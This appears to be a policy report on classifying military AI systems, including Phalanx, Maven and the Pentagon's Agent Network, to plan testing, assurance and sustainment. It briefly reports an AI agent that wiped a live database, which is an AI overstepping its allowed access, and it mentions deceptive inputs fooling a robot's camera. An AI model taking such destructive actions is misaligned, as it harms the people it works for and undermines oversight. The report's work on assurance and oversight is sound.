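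Two of the paper's examples from intelligence processing show how much systems in the same role can differ. MetaConstellation, a Palantir product, combines image-recognition models and language software with alerts that follow rules its users write. Clearview AI sells facial recognition based on what it claims are 10 billion images from the internet. Testers could read MetaConstellation's alert rules, but they would need trials to assess its image recognition. For Clearview AI, they would also need to know whose faces the images show and whether the company may lawfully use them.

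### Sorting by capability

*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes assessing each capability separately and rejects the idea that autonomous weapons form a class. People usually classify weapons by munition, delivery system or purpose, and engineers can add autonomous functions to almost any of them. These functions range from planning a robot's path, which causes little controversy, to choosing human targets by facial recognition, which causes a great deal.

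One proposal is for a public international database with four entries for every capability: a technical description, the intended uses, the programming techniques, and the known risks. The developer of an individual system would keep a longer record, which would probably stay confidential. It would have the same four entries plus the system's internal components, its external components, and the issues at the design, procurement, testing, human training and deployment stages.

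For facial recognition, the public database would list the risk that an inaccurate system leads troops to attack the wrong person. The developer's record would cover harder questions, such as whether the system can tell that someone is wounded or surrendering, and whether a disguise defeats it. It would also cover combinations of capabilities, because facial recognition raises different risks on a drone that navigates by itself than at a guarded gate.

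The entry for programming techniques could expose hidden AI, but only if the developer knows about the learned component and reports it. Outsiders would have difficulty checking the detailed record because most of it would be confidential. The proposal also has a gap in sustainment, since none of the eleven entries specifically covers maintenance or retraining. A developer could therefore complete the record without estimating how often the model will need new data.

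The approach borrows from civil aviation, where collision investigators examine decisions made throughout an aircraft's life, from design to use. Conn and colleagues suggest the final version could use documents from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and its American and international counterparts.

### Sorting by legal and ethical risk

A much longer list comes from CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy. For *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, including campaigners' arguments against autonomous weapons and work on self-driving cars and automated loan decisions. Removing duplicates and unsuitable entries left 565 questions, although a form at the front of the report gives the number as 559.

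They sorted the questions into 13 "dimensions", which fall roughly into three groups:

| Main concern | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Evidence and preparation | Adequate testing; records of how the system was built; records of its use; mission duration and geographic extent; training and education |
| Control | Degree of autonomy; necessity of autonomy; command and control; human-machine teaming |
| Law, rights and language | Continuous legal accountability; protected people and objects; civil and natural rights; standard terms |

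Program managers would pick the questions that apply to their system and turn them into contract requirements. For example, "Can the system recognise a Red Cross symbol?" would become "The system shall recognise a Red Cross symbol." The managers would then separate essential requirements from desirable ones. Commanders could use the same questions as a checklist before a mission. Stumborg and colleagues don't expect anyone to use the whole list, which would take one person about 14 weeks at an hour per question.

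They also chose not to rank the questions, because a question's importance depends on the mission and counting how often a concern appears in the literature would be misleading. Only two documents, for example, mentioned the ability to recognise an act of surrender.

The list is a poor basis for estimating sustainment costs, because its compilers deliberately deleted all but the legal and ethical risks. Some of its questions are still useful for assurance. For instance, the question under mission duration and geographic extent is whether conditions could change enough during a mission to invalidate the original risk assessment, which is a reasonable early warning of distribution shift.

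Writing a question as a requirement does not make it fully testable. For example, "Shall recognise a Red Cross symbol" does not specify the distance, the weather, or the acceptable error rate.

### A separate category for weapons that use modern AI

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, want regulators to treat weapons that depend on modern AI differently from older autonomous weapons. A system would belong to the new category if it met two criteria:

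- It needs machine learning to function, and this creates risks specific to AI, such as drift or failure in unfamiliar surroundings.
- The machine learning contributes to targeting or to decisions about lethal force, including by advising a person.

The category excludes Israel's Harpy drone because it follows radar signals with simple, predictable tracking functions. A learned tool that recommends targets is included even if a person approves every attack. Systems in the category would face closer oversight, including international standards for validation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also hope that clear rules will discourage governments from restricting civilian AI research in general.

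The need for machine learning is a good predictor of assurance problems, and an inspector can check for it. The rest of the first criterion is harder to apply, because people may disagree about whether a model's risk is serious enough. The second criterion makes sense for arms regulation but excludes much of what a maintenance budget has to cover. For example, it excludes a model that predicts vehicle breakdowns because the model has nothing to do with lethal force, even though it may need frequent retraining.

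Outsiders may also be unable to tell what a weapon's software does. The paper lists THeMIS, an Estonian ground vehicle, among the systems that meet the criteria, but says only that it "potentially" has autonomous targeting. Hepworth and colleagues point to a similar problem with "fully autonomous" weapons, which have no accepted benchmark. Simmons-Edler and colleagues partly avoid that problem by not requiring full autonomy, but an assessor would still need access to the design.

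If the threshold for autonomy is so high that no existing weapon meets it, the category may reassure the public, but testers can't use it to plan their work. Britain's Ministry of Defence set such a threshold in 2017, when it defined autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The ministry also stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the definition served this political message. The ministry softened the definition in 2022.

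Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider British guidance from 2024 a stronger foundation than the US directive on autonomous weapons. The guidance proposes certification, outside audits and a ban on delegating certain decisions to machines. But it is not binding, and it doesn't settle how to validate a model that adapts.

### Eight properties that affect how the military buys AI

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, start from the problems a program office faces and examine the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Department of Defense's main process for buying software. In the planning phase, a program office writes its strategies for testing, security and support. In the execution phase, developers deliver the software in short, repeated cycles.

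From earlier research, Lugo and Davis identified eight properties that distinguish AI from conventional software:

| Property | What the program has to deal with |
|---|---|
| Data is part of what the military buys | The quality, origin and licensing of data for training and testing |
| Models change and drift | Monitoring, retraining and revalidation |
| Behaviour varies and is sensitive to conditions | Tests across many conditions, because testers can't try everything |
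| Explanations are limited | Records that link the model's behaviour to its data and design |
| Ethics and governance affect use | Fairness, privacy, lawful use and human oversight |
| Risks pass down the supply chain | Tampering, security flaws and licence terms in outside models, data and tools |
| Models and tools change quickly | Repeated checks and adaptation |
| Performance depends on specialised hardware | Differences in speed and cost between chips |

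Most of these properties point to something a program must do or buy. However, the list has no separate entry for autonomy, long sequences of decisions, or interactions with other machines, all of which are important sources of difficulty.

The properties also describe AI in general, so a planner has to ask how far each one applies to a particular system. For example, the engine-part inspector depends on training data but may hardly drift if the part and the scanner stay the same. Two of the properties are weak characteristics for classifying systems, because "Models and tools change quickly" describes the market more than any one system, and lawful use matters for every weapon, including those with no AI.

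#### The targeting program and the flight planner

Lugo and Davis created two hypothetical programs to find out how well existing guidance covers AI. The first, based partly on public information about Project Maven, combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a person, who makes the final decision. It runs on computers near the front, where communications are unreliable.

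The second program is conventional flight-planning software. It uses aircraft performance data, weather forecasts and airspace restrictions to calculate a fuel-efficient route, which mission planners check before they send it to the crew. This program serves as a control. If the guidance is too vague for both programs, the problem probably lies in the pathway as a whole. If it is too vague only for the targeting program, AI is a more likely cause.

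Lugo and Davis followed both programs through five planning tasks. They compared each task with a collection of about 20 main documents, which ranged from mandatory instructions to advisory guides. For the targeting program, they rated the guidance on each task:

- *Explicit* guidance gives a direct instruction, such as a required document section, a responsible person or a trigger for a decision.
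- *Partial* guidance is relevant but too vague for different offices to apply consistently.
- *Absent* means that the documents offer nothing meaningful at that point.

They found the guidance generally sufficient for the flight planner in all five tasks. The results for the targeting program were less even:

| Need | Guidance for the targeting program | Main gap | Why the flight planner has less trouble |
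|---|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Required detail on the data's origin, label quality and versions | Its data already has known owners and update processes |
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific advice is in separate documents | Ordinary regression and scenario tests are enough |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, weights and settings | Ordinary version control is enough |
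| Support after fielding | Partial | Triggers for detecting drift and retraining | Updates mostly concern code and data connections |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required plan or review before development | Planners can check a transparent calculation |

None of the five needs received an "absent" rating. Lugo and Davis conclude that the department usually has a relevant policy, but often doesn't turn it into something a program office must document or review.

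Existing policy directs programs to protect sensitive data and to negotiate early for the rights they will need, but it does not clearly require them to specify in their plans how accurate the labels must be or to record which version of a data set trained which model. A program could therefore field a working system and later find that it can't retrain that system.

Missing records also make failures harder to investigate. If the targeting program recommended the wrong building, engineers might not be able to tell whether a software attack, poisoned data or a compromised model caused the error, or which earlier version was safe to restore.

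The strongest guidance on support after fielding comes from an April 2025 memo by the White House budget office. It backs contract terms for continued monitoring and recommends that agencies keep control of representative test data. It also covers rollback and the standards that a new version must meet. Lugo and Davis consider this part explicit, but they rate guidance for the task as a whole as partial because no document gives a standard method for detecting drift or a threshold for retraining. Without one, officials may treat a retrained model as a routine software update and skip the additional checks.

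Guidance on human oversight has a similar weakness. The department's ethical principles call for accountability and a way to disengage a system that misbehaves, but the pathway does not require anyone to confirm, before development starts, that the design includes a working override.

Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI route to the pathway, alongside the existing routes for applications and embedded software. Programs on this route would have to add a data annex to their plans, define triggers for retraining and rollback, and keep a record linking data versions to model weights. Their scheme therefore helps decide what a program's planning documents must contain.

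#### What the invented scenarios can support

The result on human oversight is hard to interpret because the two programs differ in more than their use of machine learning. The targeting program helps decide whom to attack and operates near the front, while the flight planner does neither. Patriot ran on programmed rules and also needed careful oversight, so the gap may have more to do with lethal force than with AI. A targeting program with hand-written rules would have been a better control. The gaps in labelling and retraining are easier to attribute to machine learning, since conventional software has no training labels and needs no retraining.

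The ratings also depend on one person's judgement. Only one of the two researchers had direct experience of defence acquisition, and that researcher assigned all the ratings. Nobody measured whether a second expert would agree.

The "explicit" rating for testing is especially sensitive to the choice of documents, and might have been "partial" if the study had considered only the core instructions. These cover variable performance and changing conditions in less detail than the supplementary guidance from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Lugo and Davis warn that offices which miss the supplement may test AI as if it were deterministic software. Even explicit guidance doesn't guarantee enough evidence, because a program office may know which trials it needs but be unable to afford them.

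The study covers planning documents as of November 2025 and does not follow the programs into development or use. It therefore can't show whether program offices filled the gaps themselves or ignored explicit instructions. GAO's 2026 survey of real projects found uncertainty about monitoring, which fits the study's finding on support, but the survey did not establish that vague guidance caused the uncertainty.

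Lugo and Davis caution that their results may apply less well to ordinary office tools, to autonomous systems unlike their example, and to other countries.

### Which schemes predict assurance and sustainment work

The schemes differ most in the decisions that they can inform:

| Scheme | What it sorts, and by what | When planners can know | Who can check | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
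| GAO | AI, by technique | Often during requirements; more surely once a design exists | An inspector with the development files | How to explain AI to Congress |
| Wood and colleagues | AI systems, by military role | From the start | Anyone who knows the plan for use | Which criticisms apply to a system |
| Conn and colleagues | Capabilities, by function, technique and risk | During design, with later updates | Mainly the developer | Which capabilities need closer attention |
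| Stumborg and colleagues | Risks of autonomous systems, by legal or ethical concern | During requirements and before a mission | Testers, contracting officers and commanders | Which risks to reduce or accept |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Military AI systems, by need for machine learning and role in lethal force | Once a design exists | Someone with access to the design | Which systems need special regulation |
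| Lugo and Davis | AI programs, by eight differences from conventional software | Mostly during planning | The program office and its reviewers | What to add to a program's plans |

The submarine detector is harder to assure than Phalanx, so a scheme that predicts assurance problems should flag the detector.

GAO's types distinguish the detector from Phalanx, because the detector uses machine learning and Phalanx follows written rules. Lugo and Davis's properties also distinguish the two, and they show that the detector will need labelled images and retraining. The record that Conn and colleagues propose would show the difference in programming technique, but the developer would still have to work out how that difference affects the budget.

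CNA's list would probably raise more questions about Phalanx than about the detector, because many of them concern accountability, control and the use of force. That emphasis suits a legal or ethical review. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would exclude Phalanx and include the detector only if its results contributed to decisions about lethal force. Sorting by role distinguishes a weapon from a decision aid but doesn't show which is harder to test.

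Lugo and Davis's eight properties are the most useful of these schemes for sustainment, because data rights, drift, supply-chain risk and hardware all correspond to specific costs. To estimate how large those costs will be, a planner also needs facts about the particular system, such as how often its operating conditions will change and who holds its training data. The eight properties also leave out the extra evidence a weapon needs when no operator approves its attacks, and the joint tests it needs when it works with other machines.

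## Five systems classified by the same characteristics

A classification that also covers those two gaps must be based on five questions about a system. Does it select and engage targets on its own? Did any part of it learn its behaviour from data? Will its performance change after fielding? Does it depend on data, models or hardware that others control? Does it make open-ended decisions or act with other machines?

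Two of these questions need a threshold, or the answer would be yes for almost every weapon. For change, the answer is yes only if the program should expect to renew its test evidence routinely, for example in each new region or for each new version of a model. For outside dependence, it is yes only if the problem goes beyond ordinary parts and repairs.

### Phalanx

Phalanx, the US Navy's rule-based gun, selects and engages targets on its own in automatic mode. It has none of the other four characteristics. Engineers wrote its targeting criteria and can check a new enemy missile against them. The Navy needs the manufacturer for parts and updates, but the system has no training data that anyone could withhold. The gun performs only a few functions, such as searching, tracking and firing, and none of them depends on other machines' decisions.

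The exact criteria and detailed test results are not public, and neither are the Navy's rights to the source code.

### A drone with learned terminal guidance

Ukrainian pilots fly many small attack drones by live video, and Russian jamming often cuts the radio link as a drone nears its target. Terminal guidance, which Wood and colleagues call "last mile targeting", takes over for the last stretch. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone then searches each new video frame for the best match and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. In a version that uses machine learning, a neural network determines what counts as a match.

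The drone does not select targets on its own, as long as it stays on the object the pilot marked. It has learned behaviour, and its evidence goes out of date quickly because snow, leaves, camouflage and decoys change what a vehicle looks like from above. Its decisions are not open-ended, because it follows one object for a short time.

Outside dependence is probable, though the best public evidence is American. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses US attempts at a harder version, in which the drone recognises a type of target by itself. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, says that the Maven team adapted its software to run on drones and trained it on a large Indo-Pacific dataset. The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. But the algorithms arrived late, engineers had trouble fitting them to different drones, and some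 manufacturers said their own algorithms were good enough. A military that accepts the manufacturer's algorithm may not get the data behind it.

Little is public about the Ukrainian modules' training data or how often they hit the wrong object. Some may not use machine learning, since older trackers match patterns of pixels by a fixed formula. A drone with one of those trackers would be much more like a conventional homing missile.

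### An aircraft flown by learned software

The best-known public example is the X-62A, a modified F-16 whose machine-learning software has flown practice dogfights with safety pilots on board. In the published flights it practised manoeuvres and intercepts but attacked nothing, so it does not count as selecting and engaging targets. A combat aircraft with similar software could be classified differently.

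Its behaviour is learned, and engineers can load a new version of the software between flights. Its decisions are open-ended, because each turn changes what both aircraft can do next. Its dependence on outsiders is unclear, because the team has integrated software from outside but public accounts don't show who holds the training data or the simulator. Developers usually train flying software by trial and error in a simulator, so a government that didn't control the simulator might be unable to retrain the software for a new enemy aircraft.

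### Maven

Project Maven began with software that found objects in drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a shared digital map on which users can find a target, compare ways of attacking it and follow the result. According to Manson, the system has about 179 data feeds, including signals intelligence. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May, in *Written Statement for the Record*, that the system had over 50,000 users. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number had passed 100,000 by September.

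Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven and a related data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. This figure shows how heavily the military relies on the software, but not how many targets were correct. People still decide what to attack, so Maven does not select and engage targets alone.

Maven's image recognition is learned, and the war in Ukraine showed how quickly its performance can change. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the training images initially came only from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and that the software was no use for monitoring refugee movements in Ukraine. Manson adds that the software was not adapted to snow or tanks. The team gathered more satellite images, asked suppliers for better algorithms, and retrained the software overnight on the column of Russian tanks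 approaching Kyiv. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* warns that moving Maven out of the desert takes more work even with the same models and sensors.

Maven's inputs change too. Stanley says his teams added new sources of signals intelligence during the Iran war and met requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. A day leaves little time for regression tests, and he doesn't mention any in his testimony.

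Maven clearly depends on outside companies. Palantir integrates the platform, and others supply the language models. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, so the military may have fewer tools to fall back on if it fails. Federal News Network's *Pentagon wants to spend millions on Palantir with few details* (2026) describes a memo that directs up to $244 million to Palantir by the end of March 2027. The memo doesn't name Maven, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money, if any, will support it. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the memo signals a contract without competition and doesn't mention the rules that require competition.

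The dependence is also physical, because software that runs in a supplier's data centre can fail when an enemy hits the building. Stanley reports that Iranian drones and missiles attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though he doesn't say whether Maven used them.

It is unclear whether Maven makes open-ended decisions. Manson says its language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but don't find targets through computer vision, whereas the BBC's sources said they helped identify targets. Both accounts may be right, and neither shows whether a model only summarises information or also plans and carries out a series of steps. Maven's error rates and the share of its suggestions that analysts reject are not public.

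### The Pentagon's network of AI agents

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the results into options for commanders "within seconds". The contributors it names are Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for coordinating AI. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that the agents will recommend courses of action while people supervise.

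The announcement states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", so the first answer is no. The agents probably use language models, which are learned, and their performance will probably change as suppliers replace those models and operations produce new kinds of data. The answer is yes for outside dependence, because the network builds on Palantir's command software, and for open-ended or joint action, because the department wants many agents to work through complex decisions on a common network.

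These are judgements about a plan. The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but gives no results. It doesn't identify the models, or explain whether agents keep memories, delegate work to each other or can change anything in the systems they scan. Write access matters a great deal. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a company whose agent wiped a live database, which it could not have done with read-only access.

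In the same article, a defence official who does not work on Agent Network was enthusiastic about the wider spread of agents through the department, but said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and governing them all will be nearly impossible. Stanley told Congress that a separate program, GenAI.mil, had already deployed more than 60,000 agents. Most probably do routine office work, but testers will have to identify any that do not.

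### What the table shows

The judgements in this table are this text's own and rest on public information. "Probably" counts as a yes in the last column.

| System | Selects and engages targets alone | Learned behaviour | Changes after fielding | Outside dependence | Open-ended or joint action | Number of yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
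| Drone with learned terminal guidance | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | 3 |
| Aircraft flown by learned software (X-62A) | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | 3 or 4 |
| Maven | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | 3 or 4 |
| Agent Network | No | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes | 4 |

The US definition of an autonomous weapon system catches only Phalanx, the easiest of the five to assure, and misses the other four.

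This result is poor only if someone uses the definition to identify difficult systems, which was not its purpose. An American version of the drone would still have to meet the directive's testing rules as a semi-autonomous weapon. Maven and Agent Network are a bigger worry, because those rules don't apply to them if the department decides they are not part of a weapon system.

### Extra scrutiny for one characteristic or for two

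If the department gave extra scrutiny to any system with at least one of the five characteristics, it would flag all five systems, including Phalanx. If it required at least two, it would flag the other four and leave Phalanx to conventional testing. The unclear answers don't change either result. Under the two-characteristic rule, one more yes answer would be enough to flag Phalanx, while two of the drone's three yes answers would have to be wrong for it not to be flagged.

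On this evidence the two-characteristic rule looks better, especially for a department that has cut its operational test office. But it can miss a difficult system. If the Air Force trained a collision-warning network on its own data, for one type of aircraft that flies in stable conditions, the network might have only one characteristic, learned behaviour, but could still need thousands of trials. The rule can also flag an easy system. A model that inspects engine parts in a depot has two characteristics if the vendor keeps the training images, even though a technician can check its work and it rarely needs retraining.

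Asking only whether a system has learned behaviour would split these five systems the same way. Learned components tend to need new evidence as conditions change, and their suppliers often keep the data, so answering yes to a second or third question may add little information. The rules would give different results for a swarm of drones that chose its own targets using hand-written code, because it would have two characteristics, autonomy and joint action, without any learning. Five hand-picked systems can't show how common such cases are, so the department would have to try the rules on a much larger sample of its programs before adopting one.

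### Why adding up characteristics misleads

The drone has three yes answers and Maven has three or four, but they need very different work. CSIS reports that Colin Carroll, a former official who worked on Maven, said in 2022 that it cost $257 million a year and employed 400 people to label data in eight-hour shifts. In Cruickshank and Kohtz's example, an armoured brigade that attends one training centre and holds one exercise spends 440 hours a year collecting and labelling data, which is as many hours as Maven's 400 labellers would together work in 66 minutes.

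The drone's program would need far fewer labellers, but it would need outdoor trials under jamming, a model small enough for a cheap chip, and a way to update thousands of drones near the front. The aircraft's program would need a good simulator, a test range and safety pilots. A planner who budgeted by the number of yes answers would give all three programs roughly the same amount of money.

A simple total also treats each characteristic as a separate burden, although some make others worse. Suppose a recogniser picks the wrong target 2% of the time in familiar terrain and 10% of the time in snow, and that an operator who checks each target catches 90% of the errors in both. The share of selections that end in a wrongful attack is then:

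| Conditions | Operator checks each target | No operator |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar terrain | 0.2% | 2% |
| Snow | 1% | 10% |

Compared with the safest case, moving to snow adds 0.8 percentage points and removing the operator adds 1.8, but making both changes adds 9.8, more than the 2.6-point sum of the separate effects. Dependence on outsiders can similarly make drift more harmful. The Maven team could adapt to Ukraine overnight partly because it could get new images and its suppliers were willing to help. If a supplier had refused, the same loss of accuracy could have lasted for weeks.

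These scores do not measure how much harm a failure could cause. Patriot would score about the same as Phalanx, because its rules were also hand-written and it could fire by itself, yet its errors killed three friendly aircrew in 2003. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, the Army kept the launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, that safeguard failed in the second accident when a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. Patriot's low score would fairly indicate how easily engineers could trace its rules, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide how carefully to train the crews.

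The consequences also depend on where and how troops use a system. If one in 1,000 of the targets struck with Maven's help in Iran had been wrong, there would have been about 13 wrongful strikes. At the same error rate, software that orders spare parts would get 13 of every 13,000 orders wrong. A single strike can also kill many people. NDTV reports that one hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation, and NDTV does not attribute the strike to AI.

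The same drone can be acceptable in one place and not in another. Manson says people in the military have argued for accepting weaker recognition at sea, once civilian ships have had time to leave a declared area. Software that can't tell one ship from another might be good enough there if friendly ships stay away, but few commanders would use such crude software over a city.

### A case on which two reviewers could disagree

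The first answer for the drone is the most open to dispute. Suppose a pilot marks a truck, jamming cuts the link, and the truck drives behind a barn. A similar truck comes out on the other side, and the drone attacks it. One reviewer could call the drone semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target and the software made a tracking error, as a homing missile might. Another could argue that the software selected a new target when nobody could stop it.

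These two reviewers could probably agree if they knew what the designers programmed the software to do when it loses the marked object, even though Just Security claims that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If the software breaks off the attack, the first reviewer is right and the switch was a fault. If it searches the area for any vehicle and attacks the best match, the second reviewer is right. If it searches for the same truck for two seconds within a few metres of where the truck should reappear, they may still disagree, but only about how long and how wide a search the policy should allow.

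The requirements and source code should contain this rule, and testers can check whether the software follows it by staging the swap behind the barn a few hundred times. The trials alone would not settle the argument, because a drone that rarely switches targets may still be permitted to search for a new one.

A yes answer would raise the drone's total from three to four, but both decision rules would flag the drone at either total. Under the US directive, however, a yes would change the drone's classification from semi-autonomous to autonomous, and it would then normally need senior review.

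## What a classification should require of a program

Senior review gives a yes to the first question, on autonomy, a definite consequence for a program. The other four questions would be more useful if they worked the same way. A program office would then know what each yes obliged it to disclose, test, monitor and pay for, and by when:

| If the system | Before contract award | Before fielding | After fielding |
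|---|---|---|---|
| Selects and engages targets alone | Fund the extra trials that unsupervised use needs | Measure wrong selections with no operator to catch them, and test the off switch | Record every engagement, and retest when targets or surroundings change |
| Has learned behaviour | Make suppliers declare every learned component | Measure accuracy separately in each operating condition | Compare each new version's answers with the old version's |
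| Changes after fielding | Buy sensor recorders and fund labelling | Rehearse one complete update | Check a sample of outputs against a preset threshold |
| Depends on outsiders | Secure the data, training settings and notice of changes | Rebuild or replace the model once without the supplier | Track which version each unit has, and keep a fallback working |
| Makes open-ended decisions or acts with other machines | List the tools and actions it may use, and fund joint tests | Grade whole sequences of actions, alongside the machines it will work with | Reopen approval when its tools, memory or partners change |

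Rehearsing an update exposes ordinary problems while engineers can still fix them cheaply. For example, a drone's recorder might save images in a format that the labelling software can't open. The duties before contract award are the easiest to postpone because they cost money before there is anything to test. Lugo and Davis found that existing guidance often doesn't require documents that address such needs.

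Congress now requires the Department of Defense to notify it within 30 days of waiving senior review of an autonomous weapon, describe the weapon and explain why it waived the review. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold report this in *The NDAA* (2026), a commentary on the annual defence act for fiscal 2026.

### Building an assurance case

These duties produce test logs, security scans, contracts and legal opinions, often in separate offices. An assurance case connects this evidence to a claim about the system that somebody has to accept or reject. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a process for building one. Most of them work in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, but their framework is not department policy.

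For every system, the main claim is that it will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. The program splits this into narrower claims and supports each with an argument and evidence. Separate reviews can miss a risk that falls between them. In one example from the paper, security testers look for familiar software vulnerabilities while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Both may fail to check whether a deceptive pattern could fool the robot's camera and send the robot somewhere dangerous.

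The process has three phases. While preparing, the program defines the system's scope, identifies its AI components, writes the claims and decides what evidence they need. It then tests and improves the system until the responsible officials accept the case. After the system is fielded, the program monitors it and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes and when an unexpected risk appears. Any reassessment can send the program back to an earlier phase.

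Take a hypothetical drone that photographs vehicles and labels them for an analyst. Its scope is summer daylight, over farmland or woodland edges, in clear or overcast weather, with one model of camera. One risk is that the analyst reports a civilian truck as a tank. The program therefore claims that, in each of these conditions, the recogniser labels fewer than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles as military. The argument is that the claim holds if four narrower ones do:

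| Narrower claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The trials match the scope | A log of the landscape, weather and camera in every trial | Snow, a new region or a different camera |
| The error rate is below 1 in 100 in each condition | About 440 independent civilian vehicles per condition, with no errors | Four or more errors in a later sample of 100 |
| The developers never saw the test images | Access records that the testers keep | A leak, or use of the images for training |
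| The drones run the tested version | Matching hashes for the weights and surrounding software | Any change to either |

The two landscapes and two kinds of weather make four conditions. In a single condition, testing the recogniser on 299 civilian vehicles without an error would support the claim with 95% confidence. But each of the four runs could have a 5% chance of passing a recogniser that is slightly too inaccurate, so the chance of at least one misleading result could reach about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). Testers need about 440 vehicles in each condition, or roughly 1,750 in total, to keep that overall chance to 5%.

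After fielding, analysts could check the labels on 100 randomly chosen civilian vehicles every month. If the true error rate were 1 in 100, they would find four or more errors less than 2% of the time, so four errors are a good reason to withdraw the claim. However, the check would usually miss a doubling of the error rate to 2 in 100, because analysts would then find four or more errors in only about one monthly sample in seven.

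Testers should also look for what the Department of Defense calls "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, if every civilian vehicle in the trials was on a road, the recogniser may have learned to label anything on a road as civilian. Testers could check by photographing civilian vehicles in fields, or by blanking out the vehicles as Shaya did.

When the first snow falls, the claim no longer applies, even if the recogniser works well in snow. Analysts can go back to examining every image themselves while testers collect winter evidence. The summer results remain useful, so the program doesn't have to start again.

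Kapusta and colleagues don't say what error rate is acceptable, which test methods to use or who should judge the result. At an error rate of 1 in 100, a unit that photographs 5,000 civilian vehicles a week could get 50 false military labels. That may be tolerable when an analyst checks each label, but it would be disastrous if a weapon attacked the vehicles. The Department of Defense warns that assurance cases take time, can become very complicated and require subjective judgements about overall confidence. Developers have an incentive to make their case look convincing, which is a good reason for independent testers to write the list of defeaters.

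### What the testing guidebook recommends

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends involving testers while the program is still writing its requirements. Department policy already calls for this, but the guidebook acknowledges that early involvement has often been minimal. Early involvement matters more for autonomous systems because engineers have to design in the means of testing them. For instance, testers can't find out why a drone chose a route unless it has software that records its decisions.

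Much of the testing would combine live, virtual and constructive elements. Live tests use real equipment in real places, virtual tests often put people at simulated controls, and constructive tests use computer models of the equipment. Tests of a mine-clearing drone could start entirely in a computer model. Testers could then add a human operator, and finally put the real drone in the water with simulated enemy ships. The guidebook warns that simulations can be difficult to make realistic and to connect to real equipment.

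It also recommends experiments that look for unknown behaviour instead of confirming that a system meets its specification. These experiments suit systems that nobody can fully specify, but like simulations, they can't easily show that a failure is rare.

Another recommendation, code isolation, could make updates cheaper. Developers keep safety-critical software, such as flight control, separate from less critical software, so that a change to the less critical part needs only limited testing. Isolation costs more at the start and depends on a modular design, so a program has to plan for it early. It helps less when the learned component is itself critical. If a recogniser determines what a weapon attacks, isolating the flight software does not reduce the retesting that new weights require.

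The guidebook is advice and doesn't assign responsibilities. It also excludes decision aids that don't physically act, so it doesn't cover Maven or Agent Network. The department has a companion guidebook for AI-enabled systems, but a program office that reads only the one on autonomy could miss it.

### Making suppliers disclose learned components

CNAS and the Alan Turing Institute both recommend contract clauses on disclosure. If such a clause required the supplier to state only at signing whether a product "uses AI", the small neural network in the earlier missile-warning example could go undisclosed, because the supplier might add it later or might not think of it as AI.

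A better clause would cover any component that gets its behaviour from training on data. It would require notice before a supplier adds, replaces or retrains such a component, and require the main contractor to put the same terms in its subcontracts. The government would also need a remedy for breaches, such as the right to withhold payment, and a way to detect them. An inspector can often find a learned component by looking for large files of weights or familiar machine-learning code, but a small network inside a sensor's built-in software is harder to spot.

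A new department instruction on software covers part of this. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction took effect on 8 September 2026 and requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software". The record becomes part of the software's evidence package, much like a list of its components. If the government bans another AI supplier, contractors could use these records to find conventional programs written with the help of that supplier's model.

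The rule is less clear about learned components inside a weapon. The missile-warning supplier might have trained its network on thousands of sensor recordings. Training arguably "generates" the network from those recordings, in which case the supplier should list them. But the supplier could read the rule as covering only AI tools that write or test code. Adding "or to train any delivered component" would remove the ambiguity.

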